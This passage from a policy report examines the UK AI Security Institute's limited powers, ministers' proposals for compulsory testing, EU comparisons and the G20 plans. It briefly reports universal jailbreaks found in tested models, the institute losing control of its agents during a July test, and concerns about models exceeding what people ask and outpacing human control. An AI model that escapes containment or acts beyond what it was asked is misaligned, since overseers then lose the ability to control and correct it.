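Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described what appears to be the same amendment in much stronger terms. In Smith's reading, it would give ministers "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Both descriptions can be right, because a clause meant for investigating incidents may be worded broadly enough for other uses. How ministers could use the clause would depend on the secondary legislation, which would also have to settle whether the institute did the inspecting.

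No British law passed in 2026 has changed the institute's position so far. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office still said that the government "will pass" the bill. The business committee's report, published a month after the amendment, still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as a gap.

### The letter of 29 November

The institute can also warn ministers directly. Its directors sent Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November, and he published it the next day. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They thought that, on the current course, AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

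They were firmer about the available protections. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as writing that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. This fits the institute's published results, since its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they examined up to December 2025. The concern about future systems is an expert forecast that no test of today's models could confirm.

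Burnham quoted the institute's letter when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister. A Reuters story in The Straits Times attributes to the letter the statement that AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". The committee's official transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), records those words as Burnham's own comment. The passage he had just read out was more cautious and called the prospect "highly uncertain".

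Burnham had other evidence of danger. The previous Friday, attackers had hit the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and he said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that they had used AI tools. He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That suggests a sharp rise, although more organisations may also have been looking for and reporting signs of AI.

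He then set out four principles:

- People must keep control of AI at every level, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly.
- Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep their models out of the hands of bad actors.

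The third principle matters most for the institute. Burnham told the committee the independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", which would give them far more access than a few days with a finished model. The Prime Minister's Office left that suggestion out of its summary of the principles and said Burnham was "offering" the institute's expertise to companies for independent evaluation, so the testing would remain voluntary.

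Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Ministers from different departments could use it to decide who responds when the institute reports something serious. His office also mentioned another £500 million from the Budget, but this has to pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier AI.

The letter was only one reason for Burnham's change of tone. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, Burnham replied that the institute and his conversations with the labs and other leaders had prompted him to intervene. Some people at the labs had told him the government needed to intervene. He did not address Byrne's complaint about Anthropic's redactions.

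### The case for compulsory testing

Pressure for a law had been growing since the summer. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records a peer's complaint that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but "have hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety". On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs another Commons committee, asked Narayan in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Byrne also wrote to him. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

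Disagreement inside the government caused part of the delay. Breese (2026) reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

Byrne's committee began taking evidence on 13 October. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned current staff of those companies, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised to assess the protections proposed in the cyber bill against this evidence.

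The committee published its conclusions on 18 November. It identified ten gaps in Britain's approach, four of which directly affect what happens to a test result. The government can't require access to a model, and it can't make a developer prove that a system is safe before release or report an incident. It also can't restrict or halt a system's deployment.

These gaps need separate remedies. A right of access would let the institute test a model, but the company could still ignore the findings. A power to halt a release would be hard to use well without access, because ministers would have little independent evidence to act on. A duty to prove safety would put the burden on the developer, but someone would have to define what counts as proof. That would probably be difficult, since the letter of 29 November found no reliable evidence that current methods will be adequate for much stronger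 systems.

The committee argued that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable. It conceded that most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. It therefore wanted international cooperation as well as domestic law, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

### Reynolds's objection

On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law that would require frontier models to be submitted for independent testing before release. He argued on the BBC's Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg that it would be counter-productive because Britain might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed his remarks and cited a Guardian report that officials feared the institute could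 lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created.

*UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. He also thought the race between the United States and China limited what Britain could do alone. In his view, having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

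Parliament could legally pass a testing law on its own, contrary to Reynolds's claim that no single country could. It already regulates foreign technology companies through the Online Safety Act, which lets the regulator Ofcom fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Reynolds's practical point is stronger, because a developer could respond to the law by launching in Britain late or not at all, which would hurt British businesses and hospitals more than it hurt the developer.

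The European Union offers a partial test, because it has legal powers over the same companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models:

| Power | UK AI Security Institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information from a developer | No | Yes |
| Require access to a model for evaluation | No | Yes, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks |
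| Restrict or withdraw a model | No | Yes, within the EU market |
| Fine a developer | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Test a model before release | Only if the developer agrees | No general requirement for developers to submit models |

Under the Act, developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A company with a turnover of €100 billion that refused the Commission access could be fined up to €3 billion. In 2025, a year before enforcement began, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the code of practice that accompanies the Act, apparently because they would rather prepare for the rules than give up the EU market.

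That counts against the idea that binding rules drive developers away, but three things limit the comparison. The EU has more than six times Britain's population, so a company would lose far more by leaving it. The Commission has also had its powers for only four months, too short a time to show how developers will respond if it uses them aggressively. And companies do sometimes hold products back, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new set of models from the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, although its dispute there was mainly about data protection.

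The last row of the table matters most for the institute, because the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when the institute does its most useful work. European law would not have required Anthropic to show Mythos 5.1 to European testers while the model was available only to American organisations. The EU can therefore act against a model that people are already using, while the institute sometimes sees a model before then but can't act against it.

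Reynolds's objection is therefore strong against a law that demands every unreleased model, but weak against rules for models on sale in Britain. A developer with no plans to sell a model in Britain could ignore the demand, and the White House might well object again. Rules for models on sale would be easier to enforce. Parliament could require developers to report serious incidents, supply safety evidence and let the institute test any model that British customers can use, while leaving access before release voluntary. Companies already do much of this under European law, so complying in Britain would cost them less than starting afresh.

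The government may already have moved in that direction. If Smith is right about the October amendment, ministers had asked Parliament for broad powers to inspect and test AI companies seven weeks before Reynolds spoke. Reynolds's position is consistent with the ministers' only if they plan to use these powers selectively, for example after an incident, rather than require a test before every launch.

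Voluntary testing did not protect British access either. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without the institute, and the White House asked companies to hold back new models, even though Britain had no testing law for them to resent. Reynolds is right that a law could make access worse, but the institute had already lost access once that autumn and got it back because Washington changed its mind. Days before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Without a law, that can happen only if the companies and the White House continue to allow it.

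## Britain's claim to lead in safety testing

The institute can't make a developer hand over a model or fix one, yet ministers say Britain is better placed to test AI than any other country. "Leading" could mean having the most skilled testers, the best access to models, the most influence on other countries or the most power over developers, and the evidence for each varies widely.

### The minister's case

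In his October speech, Narayan used the factory inspectorate of 1833 to argue that when technology changes the balance of power in society, the government has to protect the people left worse off. He compared the institute's scientists to the wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park. He argued that no country could deal with AI's risks alone, partly because developers release capable models openly, but that Britain could contribute through its "capability" and the trust other countries place in it.

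The AI minister gave the institute "a significant role" in shaping technical standards, and the institute began that work the same afternoon with its list of priorities. He also pointed to 2027, when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that he described frontier AI as a question of "democratic power" as well as national security.

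The 1833 inspectors had legal powers and the further advantage that the mills were in Britain, whereas most of the companies whose models the institute tests are headquartered abroad.

Two weeks earlier, at the Labour Party conference, Narayan had made the bolder claim that countries had to "harden and build" their defences because testing was "good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Fortune had asked him about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayan was most worried about cyber attacks. He also mentioned biological and chemical risks, and models that go beyond what people ask of them, but thought it took a long chain of reasoning to get from there to human extinction.

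He told Fortune that Britain had been doing the best testing in the world for three years and was "very uniquely placed compared to any other country" to do it. Fortune published his comments on 28 September, four days after news broke that the White House had asked two leading developers to withhold models from British testers.

Narayan based his claim on experience, skill and trust. It was Cavanaugh and Camilleri who argued that Britain benefits from having no major AI developer of its own. They wrote that the institute is well placed to be an "honest broker" because of its talent and because it is "not a product of either AI superpower". Burnham made a similar argument in September, when he offered Britain as an honest broker between competing national interests, but his point was more about diplomacy than about who owns the companies.

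Others see the lack of a British developer as a weakness. A week after the speech, Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* that Narayan had been warned that Britain would end up buying AI from abroad unless ministers urgently invested in domestic firms.

### Google DeepMind's American owner

Britain has a leading AI laboratory, but an American company owns it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another Google research team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is based in California.

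The main benefit to Britain is that researchers who might otherwise have moved to California live and work in London, where the institute can recruit them. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, had worked at DeepMind. The Treasury also collects income tax from the staff and corporation tax on any profit Alphabet records in Britain, but neither tax gives ministers a say in what Google does with its models.

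Britain's contacts with AI companies are a smaller advantage than they seem, because a prime minister can evidently reach the head of an AI company wherever it is based. On 28 November Burnham spoke to Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chair, about the pace of AI progress, but he also spoke to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic from San Francisco. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he asked both men the same things.

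Google has an office in London, but it still decides when to release Gemini and who may use it, and it is still subject to US policy. Stan reported that US officials wanted to see new models first because the developers were American. Google is American too. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind, has argued that Europe will have to follow the United States' lead on AI, according to Chatham House's *‘We are at a moment of peril with AI’* (2026).

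Parliament has a kind of leverage over Google DeepMind that it lacks over most other developers, because British law covers the company's London staff. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of gaps in British law includes weak protection for whistleblowers and insufficient controls on how companies train and use models internally. If Parliament filled those gaps, the London staff could report a danger with more legal protection, and the government would have some oversight of research done in Britain. Google could move sensitive work to California in response, but it would risk losing researchers who wanted to stay.

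### Skill and resources

The AI Security Institute describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. Being first is weak evidence that it leads in safety testing, and the United States created its own institute in the same month. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. This is good evidence that the British work is useful, because they could have built their own tools or chosen someone else's.

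Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help. They also credit the institute with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than private companies.

Britain invested heavily at the start, giving the original taskforce £100 million in 2023. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024, but that sum was for a single year, so the gap in annual funding was smaller. When the European Commission set up its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff alone.

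These figures show which governments invested early, but they are too old to show who spends the most in 2026. The latest British Budget doesn't show this either, because ministers have not said how much of the new £500 million will go to testing.

Staff numbers also don't fully measure what each body can do. CAISI can call on the rest of the US government for help, including with classified tests. The EU AI Office needs lawyers because it enforces a law. Britain may well have the largest government team devoted mainly to testing, but the Americans have more expertise to draw on when a test involves military or intelligence work.

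The institute's work may also help British business. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that a network of think tanks and companies has grown up around the institute and the Bletchley summit, and that it provides 12,500 jobs and contributes over £1 billion a year to the economy. Those figures appear to cover the whole British AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for customers and regulators, so the institute is probably responsible for only some of the jobs and money. The government thinks the industry could eventually be worth nearly £20 billion a year with the right support. That growth depends on customers choosing British testers over American ones.

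The evidence puts the institute among the best government testers in the world. It would be much harder to prove that it is the best, because CAISI doesn't publish most of its work. The institute lost control of its agents in July, which counts against it, but that was a failure to contain a test. Its measurements of what models can do have proved more reliable.

### Independence and access

A government that wants a domestic company to succeed has a reason to go easy on it. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules in the AI Act for the models that underlie products such as chatbots. Press reports at the time linked their position to lobbying by the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. The American government has an even larger stake. CAISI tests the companies Trump is counting on to win the AI race, and he told reporters that the United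 States would be "in a very bad position" if it did not win.

British testers face less of this pressure from national pride than CAISI does, because finding a serious flaw in Gemini or Claude would not embarrass a company that British ministers have promoted as a national champion. But the institute isn't free of commercial interests. The British government wants investment from these companies and Gemini for its own departments, and the institute carries out research with Google.

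Without a British developer, the institute also has to borrow every leading model it tests. Kelly reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. British access then depended on Washington for the 17 days between the first report of the White House's request and news of its reversal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute "can no longer take privileged access for granted".

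A British developer would solve only part of this problem. The institute might have guaranteed access to that company's models, but British hospitals, banks and criminals would keep using American and Chinese ones, which it would still need to test. Ministers would also have a domestic company to protect. Investing in domestic AI may make economic sense, but it would do little to improve the institute's access to Gemini, Claude or GPT.

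Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead suggest that the institute do more work that doesn't depend on seeing models early. This would include research on verification, meaning ways for countries to check that others are keeping to an agreement on AI. It would also include work on identifying AI agents and tracing their actions, in partnership with ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. Both would be useful whichever company was ahead, but they could only supplement early testing, because ministers would still need it to learn what the next model can do before people start using it.

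In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for PoliticsHome, Taylor (2026) asks whether the institute is still fit for purpose. She credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents. She also describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. The institute needs the goodwill of AI companies, but many of the people who value its work want Parliament to regulate those companies.

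Britain can still get some of the best access to AI models in the world. In November, OpenAI gave the institute an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards off, and few other governments have publicly reported anything similar. But the United States has a stronger position. It can see its own companies' models first and has shown that it can delay anyone else's access, so Britain's access depends on American consent.

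### Influence on other countries

Britain renewed its partnership on AI security with Canada on 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- The two countries will develop compatible security standards, so that each can recognise practices the other has approved.
- They will share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports.
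- Their institutes will regularly compare notes on what frontier models can do and how to test them.

Britain and Canada agreed only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so the announcement doesn't commit them to testing any model together. Canada can help Britain design better tests and compare results, but it can't supply the American models that both countries want to examine. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also brought together ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September. Three days later, its prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier AI models.

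Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly see the need to work together and that Britain should help them do so. A group of such countries could share the cost of testing and agree on what they expect from developers. Together they would also be a larger market than Britain alone, so a company would lose more by ignoring them.

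In September, Burnham said Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a global deal on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). By the end of November, the planned deal was called the "Manchester Compact" and would be based on the four principles he gave MPs, which include independent checks on developers. The Prime Minister's Office promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders met in Miami in December 2026. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

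He told MPs, according to the transcript published by Byrne, that the UK did not have "a monopoly on the wisdom" and that its role was to bring countries together. He called the institute "a global asset" and credited Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded it.

The institute may struggle to do everything ministers have promised on its behalf. About a hundred specialists would have to test new models, write international standards, advise other governments and support companies with independent evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff, whom they consider the institute's most important asset.

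Britain has had some success at bringing rivals together. China and the United States both signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit in 2023. The British government then provided operational support for an international scientific report on AI safety, written by 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) notes that the report's advisory panel included representatives of thirty countries, including China and the United States. But Britain has been inconsistent. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China and dozens of other countries supported.

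It is also much easier for countries to agree on what the risks are than on who may inspect a developer. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China to take part. An agreement without the United States would not cover the companies at the frontier, and Chinese developers could go on releasing open models for people everywhere to download if China stayed out.

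The US position is the more immediate obstacle. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that a White House official said the US would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. The G20 works by consensus, so US opposition could block a compact or strip it of substance. Even if members agreed on one, it would probably not be legally binding, since G20 declarations are political commitments.

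The two positions are partly compatible. Countries could carry out independent checks through existing institutes, such as CAISI and the British one, without creating the new bodies that the White House opposes. The administration has also softened since September, when it was asking companies to keep models from British testers. When Burnham spoke to MPs about the need for "guardrails", he attributed the word to Trump. These are hopeful signs, but none of them commits the US to letting outsiders inspect American developers.

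Timing is another difficulty. According to The Straits Times, G20 leaders will not meet under the British presidency until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long. OpenAI released several major models in the autumn of 2026, so a standard the institute drafts for Miami could need revising well before leaders approve it.

The government has also decided to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law in Britain, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham is therefore asking other countries to support independent checks that British law doesn't require. If ministers secure an agreement that covers American and Chinese developers, it would achieve far more than a British law. But a British law would show other governments that such checks can work, and it would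 still be there if the talks failed. The business committee is now asking for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

So far, Britain's influence has been strongest over how people test AI. Other countries have copied the institute and use its software, and some developers have changed their safeguards after its tests. Britain also wants to influence what governments require of developers, but it mostly hasn't done so yet.

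### Power over developers

Britain has less power over AI developers than the European Union or the United States, which weakens its claim to lead. The European Commission can demand access to a model on the EU market and fine a company that refuses, and the US government has used export controls to cut foreign users off from a model. British ministers have no such powers over an American developer that declines to cooperate with the institute.

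Testing alone also doesn't make a model safer. Someone has to fix the weaknesses it finds, limit who can use the model or prepare the people it might harm. Narayan called testing insufficient, and his answer was to strengthen Britain's defences. That is sensible, because the government can protect its own computer systems without a company's permission. But better defences against cyber attacks do little to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, and a country can't patch the computers in every business and household before a new model comes out.

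Defenders of the institute can fairly reply that reliable evidence gives it some indirect power. Its letter helped persuade Burnham to put human control of AI at the top of his agenda, and OpenAI repaired safeguards that the institute's testers had broken. In each case, though, the institute had to persuade someone else to act. It is less likely to persuade a company that expects to lose money by delaying a launch, or a government that thinks a delay would help China.
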